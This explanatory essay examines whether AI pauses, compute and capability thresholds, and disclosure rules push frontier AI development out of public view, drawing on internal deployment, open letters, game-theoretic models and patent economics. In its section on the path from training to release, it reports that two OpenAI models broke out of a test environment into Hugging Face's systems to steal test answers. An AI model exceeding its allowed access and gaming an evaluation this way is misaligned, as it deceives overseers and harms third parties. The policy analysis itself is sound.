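# Do Pauses and Capability Thresholds Push Frontier AI Development out of Public View?

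## What would it mean to push AI development out of public view?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and nearly everyone else first sees a model when its developer releases it. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and, more recently, the heads of these companies have proposed ways to slow the work or let outsiders see more of it. One proposal is a pause, which is a voluntary or imposed halt to some or all training, testing or release. Others would require developers to add safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough, or to report what they have built.

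Critics reply that such rules may backfire because a developer that cannot work openly may continue in private. This claim is hard to pin down because much frontier development already happens out of outsiders' sight, without any rule causing it. Outsiders also differ greatly in their access, since a company can tell a government agency everything without informing the public.

### From training to release

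Development starts with pre-training, in which a neural network learns from a vast body of text and other data by predicting what comes next. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular tasks and teach it how to behave. A growing share of the improvement in models' capabilities comes from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific review. During this process, staff and sometimes invited evaluators test what the model can do and how it might cause harm.

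Once a model works, the company's own employees can use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls this "internal deployment" and defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The company may later release the model to paying customers or to everybody, but it doesn't have to.

Outsiders learn how long a company kept a model in-house only when the company tells them or the information leaks, and Stix and colleagues could collect only a few cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

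In a starker case from July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. Without the break-in, people outside OpenAI would probably not have learned that the prototype existed.

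Staff use models in their own work at this stage. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that AI agents handled so much of its researchers' troubleshooting that several internal teams had stopped holding office hours. The in-house version may also have fewer safeguards. Researchers commonly experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and which companies don't release to the public. Outside experts may therefore end up examining a different model from the one staff have been using.

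The internal–public gap is the difference in ability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. Some gap is unavoidable because testing takes time. A developer that tests for months will have a wider gap than one that releases its models immediately, so a wide gap is weak evidence of bad faith.

### Where a rule takes hold

Every rule needs a trigger, an event that makes its duties apply, and the choice of trigger determines how early anyone outside the developer can examine its work.

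A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which rules apply. It can take effect earlier than other kinds of threshold because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so a regulator can ask for advance notice. The best-known figure is 10²⁶ FLOP, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses to identify training runs larger than any yet carried out. A 2023 US executive order set reporting requirements at this level, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Computation is only an indirect measure of danger, and a threshold that counted only pre-training would miss any capabilities a model gained afterwards.

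A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. It follows the danger more closely, but nobody can know that a model has crossed it until someone, usually the developer, has built and tested the model. OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" tier, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that tier. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the break-in did when Nolan wrote, a week after the disclosure.

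A disclosure rule requires a developer to tell the public or a regulator about a model, its risks or an incident. Training, internal deployment, release or an accident can trigger the requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework in which release is the trigger. A US government centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed a deadline. The centre would presumably never evaluate a model that the developer kept in-house.

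A pause can apply at any stage of AI development. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). That wait would restrict internal deployment, but it would not in itself prevent customers from using the model before the developer's own researchers could use it to build a successor.

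### Pause proposals since 2023

The first proposal to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter, which drew more than 31,000 signatures, called on all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Evidently with secrecy in mind, it also called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and for oversight of large pools of computing power. But the limit it set was GPT-4, which OpenAI had already had for half a year by the time the public saw it.

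In October 2025 the same nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published a shorter and broader text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. It specifies no trigger and no means of verification. More than 70,000 people signed it. Critics including the policy writer Dean Ball objected that it gave no detail on how a moratorium would work, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Defenders answered that a statement of consensus can prompt others to work out the detail.

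By July 2026 Dean Ball had joined OpenAI and signed a different kind of letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories, all employees of frontier companies, were worried about AI that automates AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one. The signatories proposed building on existing work to monitor model releases, the last stage of the path from training to release. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wanted monitoring to start earlier, with transparency about training and internal deployment.

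OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 6 September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until developers had shared safety standards, and he wanted those standards to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Six days later Amodei published his own call for a slowdown. In *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, Isaac (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind agreed.

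People who agree on slowing AI development can still disagree about stopping it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time for a deal with China. Since 2023, the leading demand has changed from a stop of fixed length to standards that a developer must meet before each further step. To check a stop, an inspector has to confirm that no development is happening. Checking the standards is more intrusive, because someone other than the developer has to see unreleased models repeatedly while work on them continues.

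### Four responses and three audiences

When a rule takes effect, a developer can halt the work it covers. It can withhold a model, lawfully keeping it unreleased while development or internal use continues. It can conceal work that the rule forbids, or work or findings that the developer must report. The work can also move to another company or country, either because the developer relocates or because a rival takes up what it dropped. These responses differ in what the public (including independent researchers), rival developers and the regulator can see.

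| Response | The public | Rivals | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | Sees no new model and cannot confirm the halt unaided | Same as the public | Can confirm the halt if it has access |
| Withholding | Loses sight | Lose sight, leaks aside | Loses sight if release is the trigger; keeps it if training or internal deployment is |
| Concealment | Loses sight | Lose sight, leaks aside | Loses sight, unlawfully |
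| Moving the work | Depends on the new developer | Depends on the new developer | The home regulator loses sight; another may gain it |

Whether a developer is withholding a model or concealing it depends on what triggers its legal duties. A company that uses a new model in-house for six months without telling anyone breaks the law if its duties begin at training, but not if they begin at release. Sometimes the authorities require a developer to withhold a model. Nolan recounts that in mid-2026 US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. A limit on release alone keeps a model from the public but does not require its developer to stop using it.

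It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has halted development or is withholding a model, because in both cases no new product appears. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company also reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The public had little evidence for either claim beyond OpenAI's statements.

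Moving the work elsewhere can either reduce or increase what outsiders can see. If it passes to a secretive laboratory abroad, all three audiences may lose sight of it. If it passes to a developer that publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can examine the result. Microsoft and more than 200 other companies made that argument for open weights in a July 2026 letter. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarises their concern that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Published weights still reveal much less about how a model was developed than about the finished model.

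Suppose a developer finishes a model, uses it for its own research and decides not to sell it. Suppose also that the law requires a confidential report before internal deployment, and the developer files one that includes test results. Rivals and the public know nothing about the model. The regulator knows that it exists and what the developer found, and can ask questions or, if it has the power, order safeguards. This development is out of public view, though nobody has concealed anything. Stix and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a company would share a document on a powerful system's abilities and safeguards with cleared staff and relevant government agencies before deploying the system internally.

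The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the regulator, which depends on its own staff and on what the developer chooses to write down. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic has this discretion over its published risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

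### The comparison that tests the claim

Whether the law pushed that model out of view depends on what the developer would have done without the law. If the developer would have released the model, the public now sees less than it would have. If the developer would have kept the model in-house anyway and told nobody, the law has made development more visible, because one more body can now see the model.

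Rules therefore drive development into hiding only if development is less visible under a rule than it would have been without one. A hidden model is not enough to show this. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months, but it did so before the first pause letter and before any compute threshold, so neither can explain why the model was hidden.

Whether a rule pushes development out of view can depend on whose view is meant. In a hypothetical case, a developer under no rule builds ten frontier models, releases four and keeps six to itself. Under a rule that slows the work and requires confidential reports, it builds five, releases one and keeps four. The public sees one model instead of four, and the unreleased share rises from 60 to 80 per cent. But the number of unreleased models falls from six to four, and the regulator knows of all five models, whereas without the rule it would have known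 only of the four released out of ten. The public's loss is also ambiguous, because the developer may never have built some of the three models it no longer releases, and may have built others and kept them. Only models that it built and kept, but would otherwise have released, count as pushed out of view.

Disclosure rules can also mislead anyone who only counts the unreleased models a regulator knows about. In this example, the regulator learns of four unreleased models after previously knowing of none, so a reader of its files might conclude that the number of secret models had risen since the rule took effect, even though it fell.

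It is harder to establish what would happen without a rule, because very little is publicly known about internal deployment in any period. The evidence for AI consists of the dates companies choose to give for when models were finished and released, and accidents such as the one in July 2026. Older industries offer better comparisons because, in some of them, researchers could observe similar firms with and without a rule.

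## Why would a developer hide work that it was told to stop or report?

A developer that continues in secret gives up customers and risks punishment, so hiding makes sense only if the work is worth a lot even when nobody outside can see it. Critics of a pause have tended to assume that it is. One detailed version of their case comes from an online debate in September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Pause For Thought* reports that the participants all thought AI dangerous but disagreed about what a pause would consist of and whether it would make anybody safer.

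### The case that a pause drives work underground

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that a pause would push research abroad and out of public view. Astral Codex Ten quotes her list of likely consequences. Her argument has several premises, and her opponents accepted more of them than one might expect.

Belrose assumed that some capable countries would stay outside any pause, because each could gain economically and militarily by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. She thought that most treaties of this kind fail and that a successful one would require some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim, who favoured a moratorium and set out his own version in *What's in a Pause?* (2023), replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. He cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning.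 He had also used the example of nuclear weapons to argue how hard a full moratorium would be to get, but another participant persuaded him that it would be harder than that.

Belrose also expected people in the pausing countries to keep working undetected in illegal labs, training their models remotely on hardware in countries outside the pause. Manheim partly agreed. He wrote that nobody could yet monitor an immediate, temporary pause, let alone enforce it, and that a voluntary one might be a "smokescreen" for carrying on as before and releasing models slightly later. Those developers would be withholding models, whereas Belrose's illegal labs would be concealing their work. Manheim concluded that governments should first build the monitoring, requiring developers to register the training of any model larger than GPT-3, and then adopt a multilateral moratorium once they could enforce it.

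Belrose's next premise was that the least safety-conscious researchers would join labs abroad, perhaps working remotely, and that illegal labs would care less about safety than legal ones. Manheim accepted a version of this, writing that a halt by a single company or country "differentially advantages the least responsible actors", but he took it as a reason to make the pause multilateral. Belrose's argument depends heavily on this premise, because without it an underground lab might just be a smaller and slower copy of the lab it replaced.

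Finally, Belrose argued that a pause would become harder to enforce as training hardware got cheaper and smaller, and hardly anyone disputed this. Participants broadly agreed that governments would police a pause by tracking high-performance chips, and Astral Codex Ten conceded that people will eventually be able to train cutting-edge models on laptops. Most participants therefore thought of a pause as temporary. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, still wanted a long one, because researchers had little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe and would have very little time to learn once it arrived. If that is right, even a pause that some developers evade could be worth having, because it would give researchers more time.

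The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the worry in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). During a pause, he warned, work could be "driven underground" or shift to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An international agreement could create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone complied. Some would then run covert programmes. The paper is mostly about how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligent AI, and in many cases Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent, but the risks Bostrom lists don't depend on his views about timing.

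Bostrom adds that a pause could reduce visibility without anyone breaking the law. If it exempts national security, AI work may move from civilian companies to the military, where there is less transparency and democratic oversight. An international ban without that exemption might avoid the problem if someone could verify compliance. A leading developer that slows down voluntarily needs no enforcement and creates few of these risks. But it can do so only until a rival catches up, and Bostrom put current leads at a few months.

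Neither Belrose nor Bostrom estimates how much work would continue in secret. Belrose acknowledged that some of her predictions were probably wrong, and Bostrom presents his as possibilities. The amount matters because a pause that one lab in ten secretly ignores is very different from one that nine in ten ignore. To estimate it, we need to ask when a developer would benefit from hiding its work.

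### What hiding is worth

Suppose that, in arbitrary units of money, releasing a model is worth 100 to its developer and using it only in-house is worth 60. Complying with a new rule costs 50. Without the rule, the developer releases the model because 100 is more than 60.

If the rule applies only at release, the developer can comply and release the model, which leaves it with 50, or withhold the model and keep 60, so it withholds. In this case the rule does push a model out of public view, and no fine can prevent that because the developer has broken no law. If compliance cost less than 40, the developer would release the model.

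If the rule also covers internal use, withholding the model no longer avoids the cost of compliance, and a developer that complies and keeps the model in-house is left with 10. Releasing it still yields 50 and is again the best lawful choice. The wider rule therefore brings the model back into public view, unless the developer conceals it. A concealed model is worth 60 minus the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Concealing the model is therefore worth more than releasing it if the expected penalty is below 10.

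Under a full pause, the only lawful choice is to stop, which is worth nothing, so a developer gains by hiding its work whenever the expected penalty is below 60. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent (an invented figure), the fine needed to deter this has to exceed 50 under the rule that covers internal use and 300 under the pause.

| What the rule covers | Best lawful choice | Expected penalty that deters concealment | Fine that deters it at a 20% chance of detection |
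|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Release (100) | None needed | None needed |
| Release only | Withhold (60) | None needed, as withholding is legal | None needed |
| Release and internal use | Comply and release (50) | More than 10 | More than 50 |
| All work on the model | Stop (0) | More than 60 | More than 300 |

In general, to deter hiding, the fine has to exceed (H − L) ÷ p, where H is the value of the hidden work, L is the value of the best lawful choice and p is the chance of detection. The hidden model is worth the same under the pause and the reporting rule, but the pause needs a fine six times as large because it leaves the developer with no lawful alternative of any value. Belrose's argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against a reporting rule.

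In these sums, the developer keeps the whole 60 even if the regulator catches it. If the regulator instead finds the model early and shuts it down before it is of any use, concealment brings in 60 only four times out of five, or 48 on average. That is less than the 50 from complying with the reporting rule, so the developer complies even without a fine. Under the full pause, the fine needed to deter concealment falls from 300 to 240. Early detection lowers the fine needed in both cases, but it removes the need for a fine only where the developer has a decent lawful alternative.

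### Customers, staff and rivals

The gap between 100 and 60 is the sales a developer loses by keeping a model to itself. If the model were worth only 30 in-house, the developer would comply and release it under either reporting rule, and the fine needed to enforce a full pause would drop to 150. If it were worth 90, the developer would withhold it under a release-only rule, and deterring concealment would take a fine of more than 200 under the wider rule and 450 under the pause.

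The value of internal use may well be rising. Pachocki said OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, which is a use for models that needs no customers. But a company still needs money for its next training run, and would find it harder to raise if it hid its best work for long.

A hidden project also needs staff, who may object. Some might leave, which makes the project less valuable, and others might report it. Suppose that inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding the project and that 20 employees know about it, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of telling the authorities. The chance of detection then rises to about 47 per cent. The fine needed to enforce the full pause falls from 300 to about 129, and the fine for the wider reporting rule falls from 50 to about 21.

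Objections matter even if nobody goes to the authorities. According to *The 6D effect*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a company becomes much more likely to be liable for an accident if a written record shows that someone, especially an employee, warned it of the danger. A single email can therefore make managers more cautious, but it can also lead them to discuss risks only in person. The post reports that companies tend to keep such conversations out of writing.

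The penalty needed to deter hidden work also depends on what a developer believes its rivals are doing. Suppose being overtaken would leave it 30 worse off. If it believes that its rivals are secretly ignoring the pause, stopping is worth −30 instead of 0, and the expected penalty has to exceed 90 to deter it. If it is confident that they have stopped, the figure returns to 60. But a developer that cheats alone has no competition, which could make hidden work more valuable. If that value rose to 80, the expected penalty would have to exceed 80.

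Some may be more tempted to hide work than others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. It contrasts a frontrunner, which may pause from a position of strength, with a laggard that has reason to cut corners to catch up.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government telling them to. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, and safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing makes profits grow faster, so the firms hold back only if the risk outweighs the extra growth.

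If two firms start level with each other and with safety research, g is one half, and racing together makes both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year, then pacing together makes them grow by 5 per cent. Pacing is then worth more to each firm only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than about 5 per cent a year. Even then, one firm may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and pacing are both stable at intermediate levels of risk, and that racing stops being stable only when the risk is high.

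Secrecy makes restraint harder. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result, so a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. Cheating becomes more attractive as that delay grows. The extension assumes that a firm gains nothing from hidden progress until deployment. A developer that uses its secret AI system for research would gain from it straight away, so the extension probably understates the temptation to cheat.

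### The incentive not to find out

A developer can also avoid reporting a danger by never learning of it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses firms that can pay to find out how harmful their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a firm is hiding a bad result or never ran the test, so a firm with a bad result loses less by staying silent than by disclosing it. When disclosure is mandatory, the firm can no longer withhold bad results, so information is worth less to it and it does less testing.

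Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its model has some dangerous ability. It will earn 100 if it can publish a clean test, 20 if it has to publish a bad one and 50 if customers know that it hasn't tested. The test costs 15. Under mandatory disclosure, the developer can expect to earn 60 if it tests, the average of 100 and 20. That is only 10 more than it would earn without testing, so the test isn't worth the 15 it costs.

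Under voluntary disclosure, the same developer would publish a clean result and say nothing about a bad one. Suppose customers' suspicion reduces every silent developer's earnings from 50 to 45. Testing now earns the developer an average of 72.5 (the mean of 100 and 45), which is 27.5 more than it would earn without testing, so it buys the test. Customers hear only about the clean results, whereas under the stricter rule they hear nothing.

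A duty to test changes this. A developer that tests and discloses the result earns 45, which is 60 minus the test's cost of 15. If it illegally skips the test, it earns 50. Any expected penalty above 5 is therefore enough to make it test, and customers then learn the result whether it is good or bad.

The problem is worse for a capability threshold at which the developer has to stop. If a bad result means halting the model, so that earnings fall to 0 instead of 20, the developer's average earnings after a test are 50. It earns the same without testing, so it won't pay for even a very cheap test. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, information always has some value because a firm that knows the risk can set a better price, but a firm that is no longer allowed to sell the product has no price to set.

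Polinsky and Shavell note that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should always require disclosure as well, but their examples show that real testing rules are far from perfect. American bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and didn't have to test whether the brake cables would last. An AI developer required to test a model's hacking ability could likewise run a short test with few tools and truthfully report that it had found little.

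Liability can also reduce a firm's incentive to hide risks. If a firm has to pay for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was, customers no longer need to worry about the risk and the firm gains nothing from their ignorance. The firm still wants to know the risk so that it can set its price. This stops working when the harm could exceed everything the firm owns, and capability thresholds are mainly meant to address harm on that scale.

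Polinsky and Shavell worked out what firms have reason to do, which is not evidence that AI developers avoid testing. They also could not find a simple condition that determines which disclosure rule is better overall. Frontier developers have to measure a model's abilities in order to sell it, and a test of programming skill also reveals something about its ability to hack. The incentive to avoid testing is probably strongest for tests with no commercial use, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that skips such a test has no finding to conceal, and the danger stays hidden from the developer as well as everyone else.

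### What rivals know about each other

Secrecy that keeps rivals uninformed might at least have a benefit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

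Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same level of safety, s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's success. But it also adds the same tiny amount of risk in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s equals μ ÷ (e × n), up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ at 2, both choose complete safety.

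If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones cut corners on safety to stay competitive, and the risk of disaster in the same race is one in three. If capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. The leader picks the highest level of safety at which the runner-up still has nothing to gain by cutting its own. With full enmity, that level equals the leader's lead, so a team that is ahead by 0.25 takes a 75 per cent risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5 in 12. Armstrong and colleagues drew the surprising conclusion that the danger increases as the teams know more.

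Their formulas also show exceptions to the conclusion, since public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower and skill matters less.

| Race between two teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

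Both races are safest when developers don't know how capable their own models are, but frontier developers can't return to that ignorance because they test their models. A disclosure rule can only move them from private knowledge towards public knowledge, and in the race model that change can make a race safer or more dangerous.

It also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where a higher score only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when their measure of decisiveness is 1, and 99 per cent when it is 50.

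Public information about each developer's capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but they cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Nobody knows how decisive the race to build frontier AI is. If a slightly better model helps its developer build the next one faster, small leads could grow, and publishing capabilities would be more dangerous. A confidential report to a regulator avoids this danger because rivals don't see it.

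This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model hidden progress undermines restraint. The difference is that teams in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model choose their level of safety once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can respond to cheating. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can get in the way of trust when teams need an agreement. A developer in a pause most needs to know whether its rivals have stopped, and an inspector could in principle tell it that without revealing how capable their AI systems are.

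## When do firms keep inventions secret instead of patenting them?

Companies kept their work from rivals long before anyone proposed rules for AI. Economists have studied this mainly by looking at whether firms patent an invention or keep it secret. Because a patent has to be published, economists can learn from this choice how much a firm will give up to avoid disclosure, and whether changes in the law affect what it chooses.

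### The patent bargain

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. In return, the inventor has to explain it in a public document that other specialists can follow. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2014) reviews the economic research on this exchange. The exclusive right is meant to encourage invention, because rivals could otherwise copy the result for a fraction of what it cost to develop. Publication lets other firms learn from the invention, avoid repeating the research, and copy the invention once the patent expires.

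A trade secret involves no such exchange. The law protects valuable information for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to guard it, potentially forever. The information need not be new or ingenious, and it can include unfinished work or records of failed attempts. But the law only punishes people who obtain the secret improperly. A rival may freely use the same idea after discovering it independently or working it out by taking the product apart (reverse engineering). A patent would stop the rival in both cases.

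Both kinds of protection cost money. A firm pays fees in every country where it wants a patent, and competitors in other countries can read the patent and legally use the invention. Going to court over a British patent typically costs the two sides £1 million to £6 million in total. A firm that relies on secrecy has to control what its staff know. Hall and colleagues give the example of Thomas's English Muffins, whose maker reportedly let only seven employees know every step of the recipe. The company went to court when one of the seven accepted a job with a competitor.

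Firms can also combine patenting with secrecy. Chemical companies sometimes patent parts of an invention and keep other parts secret, so a published patent may not disclose everything the firm knows.

### Why the biggest inventions may stay secret

Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, showed that when patents are weak, firms may patent their lesser inventions and keep their best ones secret. In their model, one firm finds a cheaper way to make a product that a second firm also sells. The innovator chooses whether to patent the method and how much of it to reveal. The second firm sees those choices but not how good the new method is. It then decides whether to copy what the innovator has revealed or keep using the old method. If it copies a patented method, a court may order it to pay damages. Finally, both firms choose how much to produce.

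An innovator can benefit from revealing its method, because a follower that knows it faces a low-cost competitor produces less, which leaves more of the market to the innovator. But the innovator can only prove that its costs are low by disclosing knowledge that the follower can use.

If the improvement is small, the follower won't copy it, because the saving isn't worth the risk of paying infringement damages. The innovator can then safely publish the whole method, and it must, because the follower would take a partial disclosure as a sign of a smaller improvement. If the improvement is larger, the follower copies whatever has been disclosed and risks paying damages. The innovator still patents, since it can expect some damages, but it keeps part of the method secret. If the improvement is very large, the innovator's profit comes mostly from its cost advantage, and damages matter little,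 so it gives up the patent and relies mainly on secrecy. Giving up possible damages suggests that the improvement is large, so the innovator can convince the follower of this while revealing less.

Suppose the old method costs 60 per unit and the market price is 100 minus the number of units the two firms sell. A follower that copies a patented method expects to pay 10 per cent of its revenue in damages, for example because it faces a 50 per cent chance of a 20 per cent royalty. Anton and Yao's equations then give the following results.

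| Innovator's new cost per unit | Its saving | Does it patent? | Saving the follower could make from what it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | Yes | 5 (all of it) |
| 45 | 15 | Yes | 10.2 (68%) |
| 30 | 30 | No | 8.7 (29%) |

The innovator with the best method reveals less than one whose method saves half as much. In this example, innovators switch from patenting to secrecy when the new cost falls below about 35.

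Anton and Yao suggest that the Ford Motor Company behaved like this between 1913 and 1915. Ford let journalists write at length about its new, unpatented moving assembly line, and one series of articles became a 440-page book. But the articles left out much of what a competitor needed to make the system work. Ford may have wanted its competitors to know how low its costs were without telling them how to match them. Hall and colleagues doubt that Ford could have patented the assembly line at all, because it was mostly a way of organising work. If they are right, the case illustrates partial disclosure but not a decision against patenting.

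The result depends on patents being weak. In the model, innovators always patent once expected damages exceed a third of the follower's revenue, and as protection becomes perfect, they patent and disclose everything. The follower's ignorance of the innovator's costs may matter less, since Hall and colleagues cite a later model that reaches similar results without it.

Anton and Yao's main model also assumes that the follower does no research of its own. If the follower might make the same discovery, secrecy becomes riskier, because the follower could use the invention or even patent it. Hall and colleagues describe a model by Kultti, Takalo and Toikka in which this danger leads firms to patent even when secrecy protects an invention slightly better.

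Suppose having an invention to itself is worth 100 to a firm and sharing the market is worth 40. Secrecy works 80 per cent of the time and a patent 70 per cent, and the firm earns nothing if its protection fails. If no rival can make the same discovery, secrecy is worth 80 and a patent 70. Now suppose a rival has an even chance of making the discovery and would also keep it secret. Secrecy is then worth 56 on average, but the patent is still worth 70 because it can exclude the rival even if the rival makes the discovery. With these hypothetical figures, patenting is better once the rival's chance of making the discovery exceeds about 21 per cent.

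Mosel (2012), in *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection*, combined the two arguments and added the cost of patenting. The model predicts that when patents are weak, firms patent only medium-sized inventions, because small ones aren't worth the fees and patenting large ones would reveal too much. Mosel tested this on a 2004 survey of firms with fewer than 50 employees in 14 European countries. Firms were more likely to have applied for a patent if they had launched a product that was new to the market, not just to the firm. This favours the traditional view that firms patent their best work. But when Mosel measured an innovation by its share of the firm's turnover, patenting first rose with size and then fell.

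No single estimate of Mosel's supported the pattern Anton and Yao predict. But the survey covered products already on sale, whereas their theory fits production methods best. It also didn't ask about secrecy, so Mosel had to assume that firms kept secret whatever they didn't patent. The theory still explains well why a firm might hide its best work, but it is weak evidence that most firms do.

### What firms say protects their inventions

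In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh sent questionnaires to 3,240 industrial research labs in US manufacturing and received 1,478 replies (*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, 2000). They asked research managers to estimate what share of their recent innovations each form of protection, including secrecy, had effectively protected. The averages below exclude the smallest firms.

| Form of protection | New products | New production processes |
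|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 53% | 38% |
| Manufacturing skills and facilities | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because firms often protect one innovation in several ways. Secrecy was effective for about the same share of processes as products, but patents were much less effective for processes. Cohen and colleagues explain that a process happens out of public view, so firms can keep it secret more easily and patent owners have a harder time catching anyone who copies it.

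How well secrecy worked compared with patents varied between industries. Semiconductor firms reported that secrecy was effective for 60 per cent of their new products and patents for 27 per cent. Drug companies reported 54 per cent for secrecy and 50 per cent for patents. A patent can define a drug precisely by its chemical formula. Secrecy offers little protection once a drug is on sale, because a competitor with a laboratory can analyse it.

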